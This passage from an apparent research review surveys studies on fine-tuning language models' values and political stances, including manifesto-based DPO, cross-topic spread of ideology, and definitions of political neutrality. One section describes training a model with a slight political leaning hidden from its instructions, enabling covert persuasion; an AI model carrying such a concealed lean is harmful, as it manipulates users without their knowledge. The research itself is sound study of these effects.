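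The rewriting may have changed the statements' meaning as well as their style, though. One self-direction statement originally said that "establishing my own goals" motivates the speaker to excel. The new version says that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated, which has less to do with independence. Some of the drop could therefore come from rewritten statements that express the value less well.

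Strengthening a value, by setting its ratings to 6, worked much less well. The average shift in the intended direction was 0.6 for Falcon3, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen3. The untrained models already rated most of the values highly, which left little room for an increase. The same explanation fits the Dark Triad results, where the larger change was toward traits the untrained models mostly rejected.

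Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering, whose average scores ranged from −3.6 to 1.2. These scores don't show that SFT beats DPO for Yes or No items, because each DPO preference pair consisted of two whole statements, one affirming a value and the other opposing it. DPO therefore taught the models which statement to favor, while SFT taught them to judge a statement, which is closer to the task in the Reddit test. A fair comparison would require DPO on pairs of ratings.

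### Links that exist before training

A model can also extend questionnaire answers to new subjects without training, if the answers are in its prompt. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire and told them that the answers described their own moral outlook. The models then took a political test with 62 propositions. Answers that endorsed respect for authority, rather than rejecting it, moved the models an average of 6.8 points toward the authoritarian end of the social scale. Answers that endorsed care for others moved them 5.8 points to the economic left.

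Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, compared two ways of putting values in a prompt. One prompt contained a short description of a person, such as someone who greatly values power. The other contained a value questionnaire that a model given such a description had already filled in. They measured how well the links between the model's values and its self-described behavior matched those found in people. The average correlation was 0.59 with the description and 0.42 with the completed questionnaire.

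Training on questionnaire items can thus draw on connections the model has already learned from human writing, which helps explain how 36 answers can have such wide effects. The same connections may also lead a model to extend those answers according to stereotypes about who holds which views. In Yuan and colleagues' study, training on answers favoring utilitarianism moved 11 of the 12 models toward the economic right, although a utilitarian could argue for redistribution just as easily.

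## Can political positions be trained from statements?

Training on political statements can move a language model to the left or right, even in languages that the training data didn't include. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained two models on English sentences from party manifestos, and the models' answers also shifted in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' free-text responses shifted in the same directions, but even the models trained to the right still mostly wrote left-leaning opinions.

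### Opinions before training

Weeber and colleagues first tested 15 models in the five languages on 239 policy statements from European voting advice applications. Labels link the statements to eight policy issues. Support for four of these issues, such as a larger welfare state, counts as left-wing, and support for the other four, such as law and order, counts as right-wing.

A small change in wording can reverse a model's answer, so one answer is weak evidence of an opinion. Each statement therefore came in 72 versions, which included paraphrases, a negation, a version with the opposite meaning and different orders of the answer options. Each model answered every version 30 times in each language, for a total of 516,240 answers per language. Only six of the 15 models passed at least half of the tests for stable opinions: Phi-3.5 (3B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Aya 23 (8B), Mixtral 8x7B, Command R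 (35B) and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

For each version of a statement, the model's position on an issue is

(answers in favor − answers against) / all answers

A model scores 0.6 if it favors a larger welfare state in 24 of 30 answers and opposes it in the other six. Because favoring a larger welfare state is a left-wing position, the sign is then reversed to give −0.6, so that −1 is the far left and +1 the far right on every issue.

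All six models leaned left on most issues, with law and order the main exception. Across all issues combined, the models' answers didn't differ significantly between English and any other language tested, though answers in German, Spanish and Italian favored environmental protection more than those in English. The models didn't reproduce the clear differences in political views that surveys show between European countries.

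*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a different conclusion. It tested seven models in 14 languages and found systematic differences between them, with English drawing the most left-libertarian answers. The wider range of languages may explain some of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues also had few statements on some issues (only 16 on migration, for example), so their tests could have missed modest differences.

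### Training on English manifestos

A model's similar answers in five languages could come from one shared opinion or from separate opinions that happen to agree. Training the model in English alone can tell these apart, because separate opinions in the other languages should not change.

Weeber and colleagues took sentences from English-language manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. Political scientists had already coded each sentence by topic, and two annotators decided which codes supported or opposed the eight policy issues. The training set had 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences. Each appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 preference pairs. For a left-leaning model, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones. For a right-leaning model, the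 preferences were reversed.

They chose DPO so that the model would learn from the content of a statement instead of the answer format. Suppose training only teaches a model to keep to the format, and this doubles the probabilities of both "agree" and "disagree". The SFT loss for "agree" falls, but the DPO margin stays at 0. To increase the margin, the model has to learn which statements to agree with.

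This advantage may have been small here, since the untrained models already gave a clear answer at least 95% of the time in every language. Weeber and colleagues didn't train a model with SFT for comparison.

They trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 with LoRA adapters, once toward the left and once toward the right. On most issues, the models moved the intended way in all five languages. The shifts, which they plotted without listing the values, were much larger to the right because the models had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. The right-trained Llama 3.1 differed significantly between languages only on the welfare state.

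The choice of sentences also mattered. A second training set, based on a standard left-right scale for manifestos instead of the eight policy issues, had a weaker effect. Weeber and colleagues suspect that too many of its sentences were about topics the test didn't cover.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning can change political scores even when its purpose isn't political, as in training for classification or summarization. Such a side effect is unlikely to explain the shifts here, because the left and right training sets had the same format and moved the models in opposite directions.

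In Im and Li's equation for preference training, a training statement affects another prompt only if the model represents the two similarly. Training on English manifesto sentences changed answers to German policy statements, so the model must represent political content in the two languages at least partly alike. Weeber and colleagues can't tell whether English has a special role as the main language of the training data or whether training in Italian would spread to other languages just as well. They tested only Western European languages with plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for Arabic or Chinese.

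### Unclear answers and free text

The trained models more often failed to give an answer that clearly meant agreement or disagreement. The table shows the share of clear answers.

| Language | Six untrained models | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |

The share fell by more than ten points in Spanish and French, though Weeber and colleagues call the effect minimal. The columns cover different sets of models, so training may not account for the whole drop. Some models may have replied in English to a French question, or refused to answer. Likelihood displacement could also have contributed. If the unclear answers hide different opinions, the models' opinions vary more between languages than the scores suggest.

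In the free-text check, the models wrote short opinionated statements on four issues. The topics came in opposed pairs, such as privatization and public ownership, and Llama 3.1 70B judged which side each text supported. Nearly all the models wrote left-leaning text. The lean was strongest after left training, weaker in the untrained models, and weakest after right training.

Training on agreement and disagreement therefore affected more than the choice between two answers. But these data would not have produced a model that wrote from a right-leaning position, even where the questionnaire showed a large shift. The instructions for this check were in English, so it provides no evidence about free text in the other languages.

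### Many parties in one model

An earlier paper, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024), trained a single model to give the views of many parties. It used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a voting advice application. Each prompt named a party, a language and a policy question. The preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected one was a comment by another party's candidate on the same question in the same language.

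The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with ORPO, which adds a penalty for rejected answers to supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on questions that had not appeared in earlier elections. One question was whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. ChatGPT gave almost the same supportive answer for four parties from the center-left to the right. The trained model gave a different answer for each party, and for the right-wing SVP it rejected extra support for low-achieving pupils.

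Stammbach and colleagues measured diversity by dividing the number of words that two parties' answers shared by the number of words that appeared in either answer. The average was 0.24 for the ORPO model, about half that of ChatGPT 3.5. Random answers would also score low, so the researchers also used MAUVE to compare the answers with the candidates' real comments, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

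| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 with SFT | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 with ORPO | 0.64 |

A political science graduate preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. Their advantage was in accuracy, and they won only 44% of the comparisons decided on nuance. Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO, but its output looked poor on a first inspection. They didn't tune the settings, so this is weak evidence about which method is better.

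Other studies trained models to have a fixed leaning without needing to state it in the prompt. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used a large model to write opposing answers to questions based on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. DPO on about 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning preference pairs moved Llama 3 8B in the intended direction on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. GPT-4's ratings of the models' stated opinions moved the same way.

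Training on pairs of long answers can teach a model more than a political position. In one right-leaning example from Agiza and colleagues, the speaker in the preferred answer relies on like-minded outlets and think tanks, while the speaker in the rejected answer checks several news outlets and fact-checking sites. A model trained on this pair could learn to check sources less as well as to be more conservative. Agree-or-disagree items avoid this problem because the answer contains no argument.

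### What changes inside the model

A few thousand examples are probably too few to teach a model a new set of political arguments, so a model that switches sides after training on them may already have had both sides' arguments from its original training and learned which ones to use. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which trained models to speak for parties in simulated coalition talks, makes the related claim that SFT changes a model's style but not its tendency to stay neutral. It therefore adds DPO to make neutral answers less likely.

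In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan content inside Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, partly with DPO. Tam had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates the two parties. Scores along this direction correctly rank a pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 93.5% of the time.

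Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on politics, history or science. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. Given a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model described the foundation from outside.

The narrower range could mean either that the partisan content had gone or that the model had stopped using it. To find out which, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features. Five features responded to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model on these 84 prompts.

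When Tam strengthened two of these features, the base model's text became partisan, but the Instruct model's stayed balanced. For example, with the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke". Tam concludes that the training cut the connection between partisan representations and the model's output without removing the representations.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. One of the five features was active for only one prompt in the base model. Another was active for six, including prompts about breakfast and buying a car, so its inactivity in the Instruct model may have little to do with politics. Tam also notes that the intervention moved the partisan score equally in both versions, but this follows arithmetically from adding the same vector to each.

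In Tam's earlier work, strengthening the whole partisan direction made the Instruct model write partisan text. This is good evidence that the model still had partisan representations and that they could still affect its output, so the connection between the two was probably weakened rather than completely cut.

Tam studied one small model and warns that others may work differently. The study concerns training toward neutrality, not toward a party. It offers a plausible explanation of why manifesto statements work so quickly but doesn't test it. A direct test would compare internal activity before and after training on the statements. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for six political topics and distinguishes neurons that change across topics from those that change for only one.

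### Uses and objections

Supporters of political training want models to represent more viewpoints. Stammbach and colleagues suggest asking the trained model for every party's position and having another model summarize the answers. In their one example, a summary based on ChatGPT's answers described a broad consensus on education that didn't exist. The summary based on the trained model's answers included real disagreements, though it didn't name the parties that held each view.

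Training could also be used to correct a political lean. The larger shift to the right in Weeber and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could offset a left lean, at least on a questionnaire. But an average score of zero could come from strong left-wing answers on the environment and strong right-wing ones on crime. Their free-text results also show that a lean can persist in writing. A developer would therefore have to check each issue separately, in the kind of text that users request.

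The main objection is that the same training could make a model persuade people covertly. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained models toward five positions on the US spectrum, from the progressive left to the conservative right. Training made the positions much more distinct, and naming the ideology in the prompt added only a little. Someone could therefore release a model with a slight political leaning that appears nowhere in its instructions. This would take little hardware, since Agiza and colleagues needed only one graphics processor.

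Stammbach and colleagues reply that a provider could fully disclose a model's leaning or let users choose it. This works for providers who want to be honest but doesn't stop anyone else, which is partly why Weeber and colleagues did not release their trained models.

Training could also erase national differences in a model's answers. If training in English changes answers in every language, a developer who adjusts a model for American politics may also change what Germans and Italians read. Weeber and colleagues warn that a separate dataset for each language won't solve this, because training in one language affects the others.

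One reply is that the untrained models hardly reflected national differences, so little was lost in training. Language is also a poor guide to a country's politics. German speakers live in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and a model that guessed their views from their language would be stereotyping them. Naming the country or party in the prompt, as the Swiss study did, is more precise, but it helps only when the user or developer supplies that information.

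### What counts as neutral?

Developers and governments have defined political neutrality differently, and agree-or-disagree tests measure it poorly under most of these definitions. A model that has to answer Yes or No can't present both sides. Tam argues that the left lean found in many such tests may partly result from this format, since the Instruct model gave balanced answers when the format allowed it.

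OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also criticizes multiple-choice tests. It defines bias as five faults in written answers: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. On about 500 questions, GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models.

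*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's goal of "even-handedness", meaning equally good help for opposing views, and tests models for it with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic also trains its models on first-person traits, including one about answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Unlike the manifesto statements, these traits describe how to discuss politics, not which policies to support.

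Both companies use language models as graders, and these graders must also apply some idea of neutrality. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Refusing a request can also be political. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders.

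Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines a neutral answer as one that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. Stray argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to include.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule seems to allow a model to speak for a party the user names, but not to allow developers to use manifestos to train a hidden leaning into it.

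Agencies had until March 2026 to add the rule to their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it. Outside government purchasing, the Federal Trade Commission requested comments in July on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

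The political middle also depends on the country. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models on the liberal side of a conservative-liberal values scale, with Grok close to the center. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, differing most on migration, crime and gender.

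## Does a stance on one topic spread to unrelated topics?

Training a language model on answers about one topic can change its stance on others, including topics absent from the training data. Most of the evidence comes from models trained to write short opinionated texts, so it shows only indirectly what training on Yes or No answers would do.

### From one political topic to another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They started with Pew Research survey questions on six topics: crime and guns, economic inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They used GPT-4 to expand these into about 1,000 questions per topic and to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, both under 100 words. After removing questions that also touched on another of the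 six topics, they used SFT to train Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side of one topic at a time. GPT-4 then labeled the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right.

The table shows the share of right-leaning answers before and after training on right-leaning answers about race.

| Topic tested | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
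| Crime and guns | 46.1% | 59.2% | 32.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic inequality | 16.9% | 78.4% | 9.1% | 89.3% |
| Gender and sexuality | 9.5% | 30.2% | 2.4% | 54.4% |
| Immigration | 48.1% | 42.4% | 30.5% | 82.4% |
| Science | 38.4% | 30.6% | 4.8% | 40.5% |

GPT-3.5 moved strongly to the right on every topic. Llama-2-7B gave fewer right-leaning answers on immigration and science, but its left-leaning answers fell even more because many answers became neutral. In a clear exception, training Llama-2-7B on right-leaning answers about immigration reduced its share of right-leaning answers about guns from 46.1% to 26.9%.

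These tests prompted the models to respond with a distinct political ideology. The shares therefore show which side a model takes when told to take one and may overstate how often it would take a side in ordinary use.

Training Llama-2-7B on only 100 answers about gender was enough to move its answers on economics and race toward the side the gender answers supported. A set of 1,000 answers still had a substantial effect when mixed with about 52,000 general instructions.

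All six topics divide Americans along party lines, and the training answers were openly political. A model that learned to answer like a conservative on race could do the same on guns, because its original training included what conservatives say about guns. It is less clear that training on technical answers about taxes would spread to other topics in this way.

### Economics and country music

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether a stance on economics spreads to unrelated topics in GPT-4.1. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. They told it to write dry academic prose and not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a separate model on each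 set of answers, and named the models Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

Two other models, Music-Right and Music-Left, learned from 100 short answers about musical taste. The answers for Music-Right favor country music, and those for Music-Left favor pop, indie and hip-hop.

Graham and colleagues call the spread of a stance to other subjects ideological generalization, and they propose two measures of it. Both start from a lean score between 0 (right) and 1 (left), which GPT-4.1 gives to each answer. The shift in a category k, such as criminal justice, is

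Δ_k = average score of the trained model − average score of the original model

*Generalization breadth* is the range of categories in which this shift differs significantly from zero. *Generalization amplification* is the part of the shift that goes beyond what a prompt can achieve:

amplification = Δ_k of the trained model − Δ_k of the prompted model

The prompted model is the original GPT-4.1 with five of the training examples in its prompt. The table shows the shifts in four of the ten main categories and the average over all ten.

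| Category | Econ-Right | Econ-Balanced | Econ-Left | Music-Right | Music-Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| Average of ten | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

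Econ-Right and Econ-Left moved in opposite directions in all ten categories. They also shifted on questions about everyday matters such as consumer preferences. They moved very little on questions about hobbies and games, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. One hundred remarks about music had about as much effect as 200 paragraphs of economics.

Econ-Balanced also moved to the right in every category. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics data has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. A simpler reading is that balanced answers made the model more balanced. The original model's average score was about 0.58, so a shift of −0.05 brought it closer to the midpoint of 0.5. Compared with Econ-Balanced, training on right-leaning answers moved the model by about 0.15 and training on left-leaning answers moved it by about 0.25.

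The music answers express more than musical taste. For example, the Music-Right answer to a question about what to play for children recommends Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy". The model could have learned traditional moral views from such remarks, and those views are much closer to politics than a liking for country music is.

Data closer to what a company might use had similar effects. Right- and left-leaning answers to 62 practical finance questions shifted the model about three quarters as much as the academic ones. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the voice of a consultant who stresses diversity and inclusion, moved the model left by 0.15. Human-written explanations from think tanks also shifted the model, by −0.07 and +0.11, but these were openly about policy.

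### A new ideology or less restraint?

Graham and colleagues also tried to provoke extreme answers with 85 prompts that invite hard-right views and 85 that invite hard-left ones. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1.

| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
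| Econ-Right, chat tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Econ-Left, chat tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Econ-Right's score on the left-wing test rose by 0.20, slightly more than on the right-wing test, which suggests that training changed more than its ideology. Econ-Balanced scored as high as Econ-Right on the right-wing test, though its training answers were neutral.

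The scoring explains part of this. The judge rated how strongly each answer resisted the extreme view, and the extremity score is one minus that rating. A neutral answer or an unexplained refusal scores about 0.5. A model that stopped arguing against extreme views would therefore get a higher extremity score, even if it didn't endorse any of them.

A rerun of the right-wing test, with five answers per prompt instead of three, showed clearer differences between the models. Extremity was 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 for Econ-Balanced and 0.40 for Econ-Right. The increase with balanced data was therefore more than half as large as the increase for Econ-Right.

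Claude also rewrote the same economic arguments in the conversational style of a normal assistant, which helps separate the effect of the content from that of the tone. The right-leaning chat version still raised extremity by 0.20 on the right-wing test, but by only 0.03 on the left-wing test. The left-leaning version showed the reverse pattern. The economic content probably moved the models' ideology, while the academic tone made them less likely to object to whatever the user proposed.

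On 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, Econ-Right and Econ-Left both pushed back more than the original model did (0.82 compared with 0.74), so they hadn't become less cautious about everything. A model trained on false food-safety advice scored only 0.10 on the same prompts and at least 0.60 on both extremity tests. Its training seems to have taught it to accept fringe claims of any kind.

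Some individual answers were clearly ideological. When asked for its opinion of Black people, Econ-Right attributed the remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences rather than to discrimination. Econ-Left wrote that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it, but it was responding to a request for the best case for violent revolution.

### The same examples in a prompt

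For the amplification measure, the prompt instructed GPT-4.1 to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, so that the comparison with training would fairly test whether prompting can spread the stance. On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples moved the answers by −0.21 when placed in the prompt, nearly as much as the −0.26 from training on them.

On other subjects, training amplified the effect of the right-leaning examples much more than that of the left-leaning ones. The left-leaning examples moved the ten categories by an average of +0.15 in the prompt and about +0.20 through training, an amplification of only 0.04. The right-leaning examples moved them by only −0.01 in the prompt but about −0.20 through training.

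Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview which way training will move a model and on which subjects. That would have worked for Econ-Left. For Econ-Right, a developer would have seen almost no spread from prompting, and on criminal justice the prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while training moved it 0.31 to the right. The prompt also contained only five examples, while training used 200, repeated four times each. A prompt with all 200 would show whether training has an effect of its own or just uses more data.

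### Other models and tests

Replications support the general effect but weaken the case that right-leaning economics answers are what move a model to the right. On Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, the average shift was −0.04 (negative is rightward) after training on right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 after training on left-leaning ones. Balanced answers moved the model further right than right-leaning answers did, with an average shift of −0.06.

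The Political Compass gave a similar result for GPT-4.1. On its economic scale, from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, the original model scored −8.4, Econ-Right −4.0 and Econ-Balanced −3.5. The effect was clearer for Music-Right, which scored +3.4 and, on Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament. The original model agreed most with the Greens.

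Graham and colleagues also ran a test without the judge model, whose own views could have affected the scores. They gave GPT-4.1 and its trained versions 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, and the models answered each with one letter. The original model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time, Econ-Balanced 59%, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%. These figures average over both orders of the options. Econ-Right reversed its usual choice on 40% of the items when the order changed, and its shift from the original model would have seemed about 40% larger if the right-leaning option had always come first.

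Adding 200 neutral examples to each set of 200 economics answers reduced the spread more for Econ-Right than for Econ-Left. Econ-Right's average shift fell to −0.02, and its shift remained significant in only two of the ten categories. Econ-Left kept about half its shift, which remained significant in all ten, perhaps because GPT-4.1 leaned left from the start. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect persisted despite much heavier dilution, but they used five times as many examples, all of them openly political.

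The confidence intervals in these tests account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. Training again on the same 200 answers might give somewhat different shifts, so small gaps between two models, like the one on Gemma, are weak evidence.

### Spread from style and taste

GPT-4.1 became more authoritarian on the Political Compass after training on 848 passages about evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, which GPT-4o mini had rewritten in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o mini rated nearly all the rewritten passages politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. A smaller effect remained when half of the data kept Wallace's wording. Because Trump is a very recognizable politician, the result doesn't show that style in general carries political views.

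Graham and colleagues' food-safety data can be used to test for this spread without a famous voice. One set of answers gave accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine. The model trained on those answers was more sympathetic to users with dangerous delusions, and its pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.58. It also scored as more credulous on religion, gardening and hobbies, but the judge was rating style on those topics, so the scores may only show that the model kept its new tone.

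Training on subtler differences in style may not change a model's opinions at all. Four small models, each trained with DPO on ratings of neutral conversations by people in one country, did not reliably shift toward that country's views. With only half a billion parameters and about 600 preference pairs per model, the experiment could have missed a weak effect.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) uses the training data closest to one-word answers. Every example paired a question about the model's favorite sports team with an answer giving only a team's name. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

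Both models' political answers changed in much the same way. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both trained models often rated it at 0. Both sometimes rated support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always answered 9. Their answers also became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion, a combination that doesn't fit either party.

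Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model tends to deny having any. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain an unusual rating, they sometimes contradicted it or wrote nonsense. The training data may have caused some of this incoherence, because no single fan has 99 favorite teams. Training a third model on teams from all over the country would show whether the teams' locations mattered.

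### Who would give such answers?

The leading explanation is that a model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the underlying idea that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. For example, an economist who distrusts regulation probably also has views on crime, and the model has been trained on enough text by such people to guess them.

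A simple calculation shows why a small dataset could be enough. Suppose a model initially puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the speaker is progressive rather than conservative, and a conservative is 1.5 times as likely as a progressive to give each training answer. After 10 such answers, the odds are 1.5^10/4, or about 14 to 1, that the speaker is conservative. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how weak evidence can add up when it consistently favors one side.

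The account also fits some of the mixed results. Graham and colleagues trained another model to answer questions about music like a classical music snob. Its views moved to the right on personal relationships and to the left on the environment. A haughty professor might well hold that mixture of views, but this explanation came after the result. If any pattern can be matched to some character, the account predicts little.

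Two results fit poorly with the explanation that the model infers who the speaker is. Fans of Southern teams and fans of coastal teams should have different politics on average, yet Terry's two models shifted in the same direction. Five right-leaning examples in a prompt also didn't shift GPT-4.1 on other subjects, though they should have done so at least a little if inferring the speaker were all that mattered.

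Word associations may also contribute. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right" side (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time, Econ-Right 54% and Econ-Left 42%. Conservative views give no reason to prefer a physical direction, so the training seems to have strengthened a link to the words themselves. The choice between east and west, where the political words don't apply, didn't change.

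*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* looks for a mechanism inside the model. It trains four small Llama and Qwen models on Chen and colleagues' data, then finds the neurons whose activity differs most between the left-trained and right-trained versions. About 4.35% of all neurons were in this group for every topic, and the paper calls them "general political neurons". Another 0.65% or so were specific to single topics.

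Copying the general neurons' activity from a model trained toward right-wing stances into the original model moved the original's answers to the right on all six topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic. If a model stores much of its politics in one shared set of neurons, training that adjusts that set will change its answers on many subjects.

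Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread, but freezing random neurons did not. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, but its results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this is an absolute drop of 0.21 in the error measure, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, which would be a relative reduction of about a third. The relative reduction ranged from 8% after training on science to 49% after training on crime.

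The neurons are compatible with the persona account, since a model could use a shared set of them to represent a political character. They could equally represent a left-right scale without any character. Graham and colleagues suggest looking inside their trained models for a single identity that drives the changes, but haven't yet done so. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* examines whether such spread follows general laws, a question covered in a later section.

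### What remains unknown about Yes or No data

Chen and colleagues, Graham and colleagues, the study of political neurons and the Trump-style training all used free text. Yes or No items also hold clues about the speaker, in which statements get a Yes, but each example holds fewer clues than free text does, and the model gets no practice in writing like that person.

Evidence from training models only on the letters of multiple-choice answers is mixed. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained models to match the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, but made no visible difference to free-form answers. The paper attributes this to training only on the option letters.

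That result may be weak evidence about stances, because the models were trained to reproduce the range of human opinion rather than one side of it. Models often put nearly all their probability on one option. Learning to spread that probability across the options would improve the match with human answers on every topic without changing any opinion. The comparison of free-form answers was also only qualitative.

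As the previous section described, DPO on manifesto statements shifted free text, but those statements covered the same policy issues as the test. The result shows that a stance trained through agree-or-disagree answers can carry over into writing, but it leaves open whether training on taxes would also shift what a model writes about criminal justice.

The forced-choice test shows that a stance learned from paragraphs can change one-letter answers on unrelated subjects. None of these studies tested the reverse, whether a stance learned from Yes-or-No answers changes what a model writes about unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues' materials would make this fairly simple to test. A researcher could turn the 200 economics answers into statements, train one model to accept the right-leaning ones and reject the left-leaning ones, and train a second with the answers reversed. A third model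 could be trained on uncontroversial economic facts in the same format as a control. Comparing the models' answers to open questions about crime, health and music would then show whether the stance had spread beyond economics.

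## Does the trained model act as it describes itself?

A language model's description of itself poorly predicts how it behaves. Training or prompting can make a model describe itself as cautious or agreeable without changing what it writes or chooses to match. Preference training can change a model's choices as well as its self-description, but the clearest evidence for this comes from training on whole replies rather than Yes or No answers.

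Suppose a developer has trained a model to be risk-averse. The easiest test is to repeat the training questions in new words. A different questionnaire about risk is harder, because the model has to apply the trait to unfamiliar statements. Free text is harder still, because a user who asks for advice about savings gives the model no statement to agree or disagree with. The hardest test is a task in which choices have consequences, such as a card game where some cards lose points.

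### Steadier answers to reworded questions

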